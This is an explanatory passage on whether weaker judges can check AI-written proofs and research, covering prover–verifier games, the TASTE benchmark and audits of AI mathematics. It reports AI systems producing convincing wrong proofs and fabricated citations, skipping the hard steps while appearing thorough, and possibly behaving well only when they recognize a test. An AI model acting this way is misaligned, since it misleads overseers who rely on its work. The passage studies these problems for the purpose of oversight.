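Developers can also train the author to write work that a weak judge can check. In a *prover–verifier game*, a helpful prover writes correct solutions, a sneaky prover writes convincing wrong ones, and a smaller verifier learns to tell them apart. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used such a game to train a model on school mathematics. People with limited time found its solutions easier to check, but it answered only about 60 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

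Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. Training has three parts:

1. A solver learns only to get the right answer. After that, it no longer changes.
2. A translator learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that the verifier finds convincing, without changing the answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.
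3. The verifier learns to tell correct proofs from wrong ones. The translator then trains again, against the improved verifier.

A faithful translator also has to write up the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, the reward therefore reverses, and the translator loses reward if its proof is more convincing than average. This discourages it from making honest errors look good.

The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent. A model trained in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game got only 22.3 per cent right. They acknowledge that this model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the difference.

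In theory, the game ends with a verifier that accepts every correct translation and no wrong proof. Kim and Lee proved this for perfect play, which real training only approximates. They did not publish acceptance rates. The closest evidence is that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their solver and verifier were small, older models working on school mathematics.

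The method needs an answer key, because the verifier is trained on labels that are always right and the sneaky translator needs the true answer in order to avoid it. Nobody has such a key for alignment proposals. Developers could train a model on mathematics and hope that it would also write checkable proposals, but Kim and Lee didn't test that.

### Judging proposals for safety research

Wentworth's argument was about alignment proposals. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, provides some evidence on how well people and models judge a related kind of document, plans for experiments. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 plans, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of plans for which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one of the two.

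Other researchers shared that preference about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time, only narrowly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. None of the other models was clearly better than chance. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

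The 77 per cent figure applies only to the clearest cases. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. If each comparison has a right answer, one of the two researchers is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 23.5 per cent. If they err independently and are right more often than not, the rate is about 38 per cent. All the proposals came from the same model and had survived several rounds of selection, so they may have been unusually similar in quality.

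Discussion did not help across the board:

| Judgments compared | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

After discussion, only 65 of the 353 comparisons involved strong confidence. Talking to a colleague seems to have helped researchers recognize which of their judgments others would share, but it did not increase their overall agreement.

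TASTE has no acceptance rates for good and bad proposals, because nobody knows which proposals were good. Researchers can all agree and still be wrong, like readers who believe a convincing falsehood. The researchers also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, about six minutes each, plus an hour of discussion. Christiano's claim was about long evaluations, so these results don't refute it.

About a third of the disagreements in the recorded discussions arose because someone misread a proposal, found it confusing or did not know about earlier work. More time for careful reading could resolve most of these. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Rereading the proposal would not settle those, but running the experiment might.

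## Audits of AI-written mathematics and research

Finished mathematics is easier to audit than the research plans in TASTE. Experts can usually settle whether a proof is correct, even if it takes days, and in 2026 they did this for several batches of AI-written proofs.

### Two hundred answers to Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps an online database showing which are still open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried a system built on Google DeepMind's Gemini model on 700 of the open ones. The system wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical language and checked them itself. Human experts then examined the 212 answers that passed. They found 12 too ambiguous to grade and reached these verdicts on the other 200:

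| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but beside the point | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and to the point | 13 | 6.5% |

Answers in the middle row solve the problem as worded, but under a reading that Erdős can't have intended.

These figures cover only answers that passed, so they don't directly give the verifier's false acceptance rate. But if the system made one attempt at each problem, at most 637 attempts were wrong, and the verifier accepted at least 137 of them, or at least 21.5 per cent. By the odds formula, its likelihood ratio would then be below 5 even if it accepted every correct answer, which would make it a weak filter for problems this hard.

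Selection probably explains the large number of answers that miss the point. Careless wording often makes a problem much easier. Suppose it left a loophole in 70 of the 700 problems, and the system solved 70 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. The system would then produce about 49 answers that exploit a loophole and 13 real solutions, close to what the experts found, even though nine in ten problems were worded properly.

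Of the 13 problems in the final count, only five had seemingly novel solutions; the other eight had solutions already in the literature. A week after posting the first version, Feng and colleagues moved the result on problem 935 from the novel group to the rediscoveries. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cautions against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs.

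A proof checker doesn't detect whether a result is already known. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean, a language whose proofs software can check. The proof of one of them, problem 397, was valid, but the problem wasn't really open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that it had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

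### Questions with unpublished answers

Because Erdős problems are public, a model may reproduce a solution from its training data instead of finding one. To avoid this, a group of mathematicians set up First Proof, which uses questions from their own research whose answers they have not yet published. The first ten questions appeared in February 2026 in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026).

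Nobody formally graded that round. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the organizers found that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. OpenAI thought six of its ten attempts were probably correct, and mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that people chose some of the entries from several attempts, so those proofs had already been screened by a person.

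Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that the proofs were hard to check because they contained mistakes no human who understood the vocabulary would make (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Reviewers often take fluent use of technical terms as a sign of competence, which is reasonable with human authors but makes a model's errors more convincing.

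For the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. At least two referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning fixes too routine to need review. Three of the four systems were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and check its work. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, instructed not to stop until it had a complete proof.

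| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. ProofCouncil lost one problem to a technical fault, and similar faults may have hurt Momus's results. UCLA Moonshot used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model and cost 41 times as much as running that model alone, but the same number of its solutions passed. Its extra checks may have improved individual proofs, but they did not remove most of the errors.

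At least five of the 22 failed solutions were presented as incomplete, so they were not convincing falsehoods. That leaves at most 17 failed solutions that were presented as complete, so at least half of all solutions presented as complete were correct.

Some of the others were very misleading. ChatGPT's solution to a geometry problem easily derived the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere. That difference was the whole difficulty of the problem, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

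Referees repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions handled routine steps in meticulous detail and skipped the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". This fits Wentworth's claim that effort goes into qualities the judge can see. A simpler explanation could be that models are better at routine steps.

The mathematicians had recorded how much work each problem took or should take, so their estimates can be compared with the results:

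| Problem | Estimated human effort | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |
| Discrete geometry | About 4 years, off and on, for the original version | 3 of 4 |

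The effort a problem takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems. The discrete geometry problem was a variant of one that Richard Schwartz had already solved and published, and all three successful systems adapted his proof. Two of them copied even its labels without citing it. How close a problem is to something in the literature seems to matter most, which fits the idea that the base distribution determines how often a model has to guess.

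The third round, in October 2026, introduced negative scores for wrong answers, the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing. *From Solvers to Research* notes that blank answers and admitted partial results scored zero. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three and Humanize solved none.

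Siege declined five problems and answered three of the other five correctly. Humanize made major errors in every solution it submitted. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists it as using the open-weight model Kimi K3. Humanize spent about $2,000, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, but the heavy spending didn't make up for its weaker model. A penalty for errors helps only if a system can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong.

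### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by a model it had not released. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies with the statement. One 199-page paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for error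 in it. Someone outside OpenAI had already replicated the check.

For the remaining 58 per cent, readers have to trust OpenAI's selection or check the argument by hand. OpenAI has warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). By 10 October, OpenAI's record of changes listed three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs. If each concerned a different problem, these 17 proofs account for about 5 per cent of the 372. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for frontier mathematics.

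But the 5 per cent figure includes only errors found so far, and few experts can have read much of the material in four days. First Proof needed 30 referees and two days to review 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that pace, the same number of referees would need 37 days for 722 papers, and some of OpenAI's papers are far longer than 12 pages.

Some results also depend on others in the release. A 62-page paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The paper relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 86 per cent.

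OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published results on roughly one in eleven. This selection matters for the papers without formal proofs, because even a good filter lets many errors through when it screens thousands of failures. If 3,600 attempts produced wrong proofs, a filter with a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent would accept 36 of them, and one with a rate of 5 per cent would accept 180. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs, so outsiders can't work out how strict its filter was.

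### Research that no proof can settle

Most AI research depends on experiments that answer the question being asked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The papers' original authors graded the results, because Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review too overstretched and inconsistent for this purpose.

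The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both papers. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result. The authors were good judges because they already knew one answer to the question, though this may have made them less open to a different approach. Since the papers were rejected for lack of progress, some of the agents' claims may still have been correct but beside the point, like many of the Erdős answers.

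Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail on both questions one time in four.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) evaluated the work of automated researchers with measurements instead of expert judgement. The automated researchers proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass its safety rules. They optimized scores on several public benchmarks for each behaviour while trying to preserve the model's general ability. Giving them initial ideas from experienced human researchers did not improve the results.

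A method can raise these scores without fixing the problem, for instance by teaching the model to recognize the style of one benchmark's questions. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the strongest methods on a benchmark that was not used in the optimization, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over in all three cases.

The held-out benchmark can show that a method works only on the benchmarks it was optimized for, just as held-out examples can show that a network has overfitted. The longer conversations are a harder test because the model has more chances to return to the old behaviour. The check on general ability catches crude solutions, such as a model that avoids deception by refusing to answer anything.

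However, none of these tests can expose an error that all the measurements share. Suppose every test of deception misses answers that are literally true but misleading. A method that replaces lies with such answers will improve every score, including the held-out one. Trying the method on a larger model won't reveal the problem, because the same test can be wrong about both models. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could also pass every test. So the results are good evidence against narrow overfitting, but weaker evidence that the methods removed the underlying problem.

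Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Wentworth worries mostly about problems that nobody can yet measure, which have no held-out benchmark.

### How the filter and the problem change the result

The audits of mathematics used different problems and standards, so the table is only a rough comparison.

| Solutions | First filter | Number checked | Result |
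|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, Gemini | The system's own verifier | 200 | 6.5% correct and to the point, 25% beside the point, 68.5% wrong |
| First Proof, second round | The system's own checks, if any | 39 | 44% passed, 56% did not |
| Conjectures about integer sequences | Formal proof | 44 | No mismatched statements found |

The last row describes an earlier project discussed in *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The project's system settled 44 conjectures with formal proofs, and a person confirmed that each formal statement matched the original. *OEIS Open* says some mismatches are still expected among its own problems, and warns that incorrectly formalized conjectures are probably easier to settle than correctly formalized ones. The same selection effect would explain the Erdős answers that were beside the point.

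The difficulty of the problems matters just as much, as two tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate. It solved seven of First Proof's ten problems for less than $4 each. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version had a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems that researchers had chosen for their interest and difficulty. It solved two, both with formal proofs, while four other models solved none.

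Suppose that a weaker judge, which accepts every correct proof and 21.5 per cent of wrong ones, had checked both sets of answers, and that every failure was a complete but wrong proof. On First Proof, about 8 per cent of the accepted proofs would be convincing falsehoods. On the Erdős problems, the same judge would accept the two correct proofs and about 14 wrong ones, so the share would be 88 per cent. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because a judge's error rate may also change with the difficulty of the problem.

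The choice of problems also affects the results. Before the second round of First Proof, the organizers tried each problem on several models and kept ten that none of them solved. This makes the failure rate higher than it would be on an ordinary mix of questions. On the other hand, every First Proof problem already had a human proof of limited length, which an open problem may not have.

Published reports of successes often leave out failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, each with a Lean proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Leaving out the failures makes the model look more reliable than it is, though it doesn't make a formally proved result less certain.

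Most of these systems are out of date. The Gemini results are from January 2026, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with GPT-6 Astra within months of the second First Proof round. A newer model would probably solve more of the same problems, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot.
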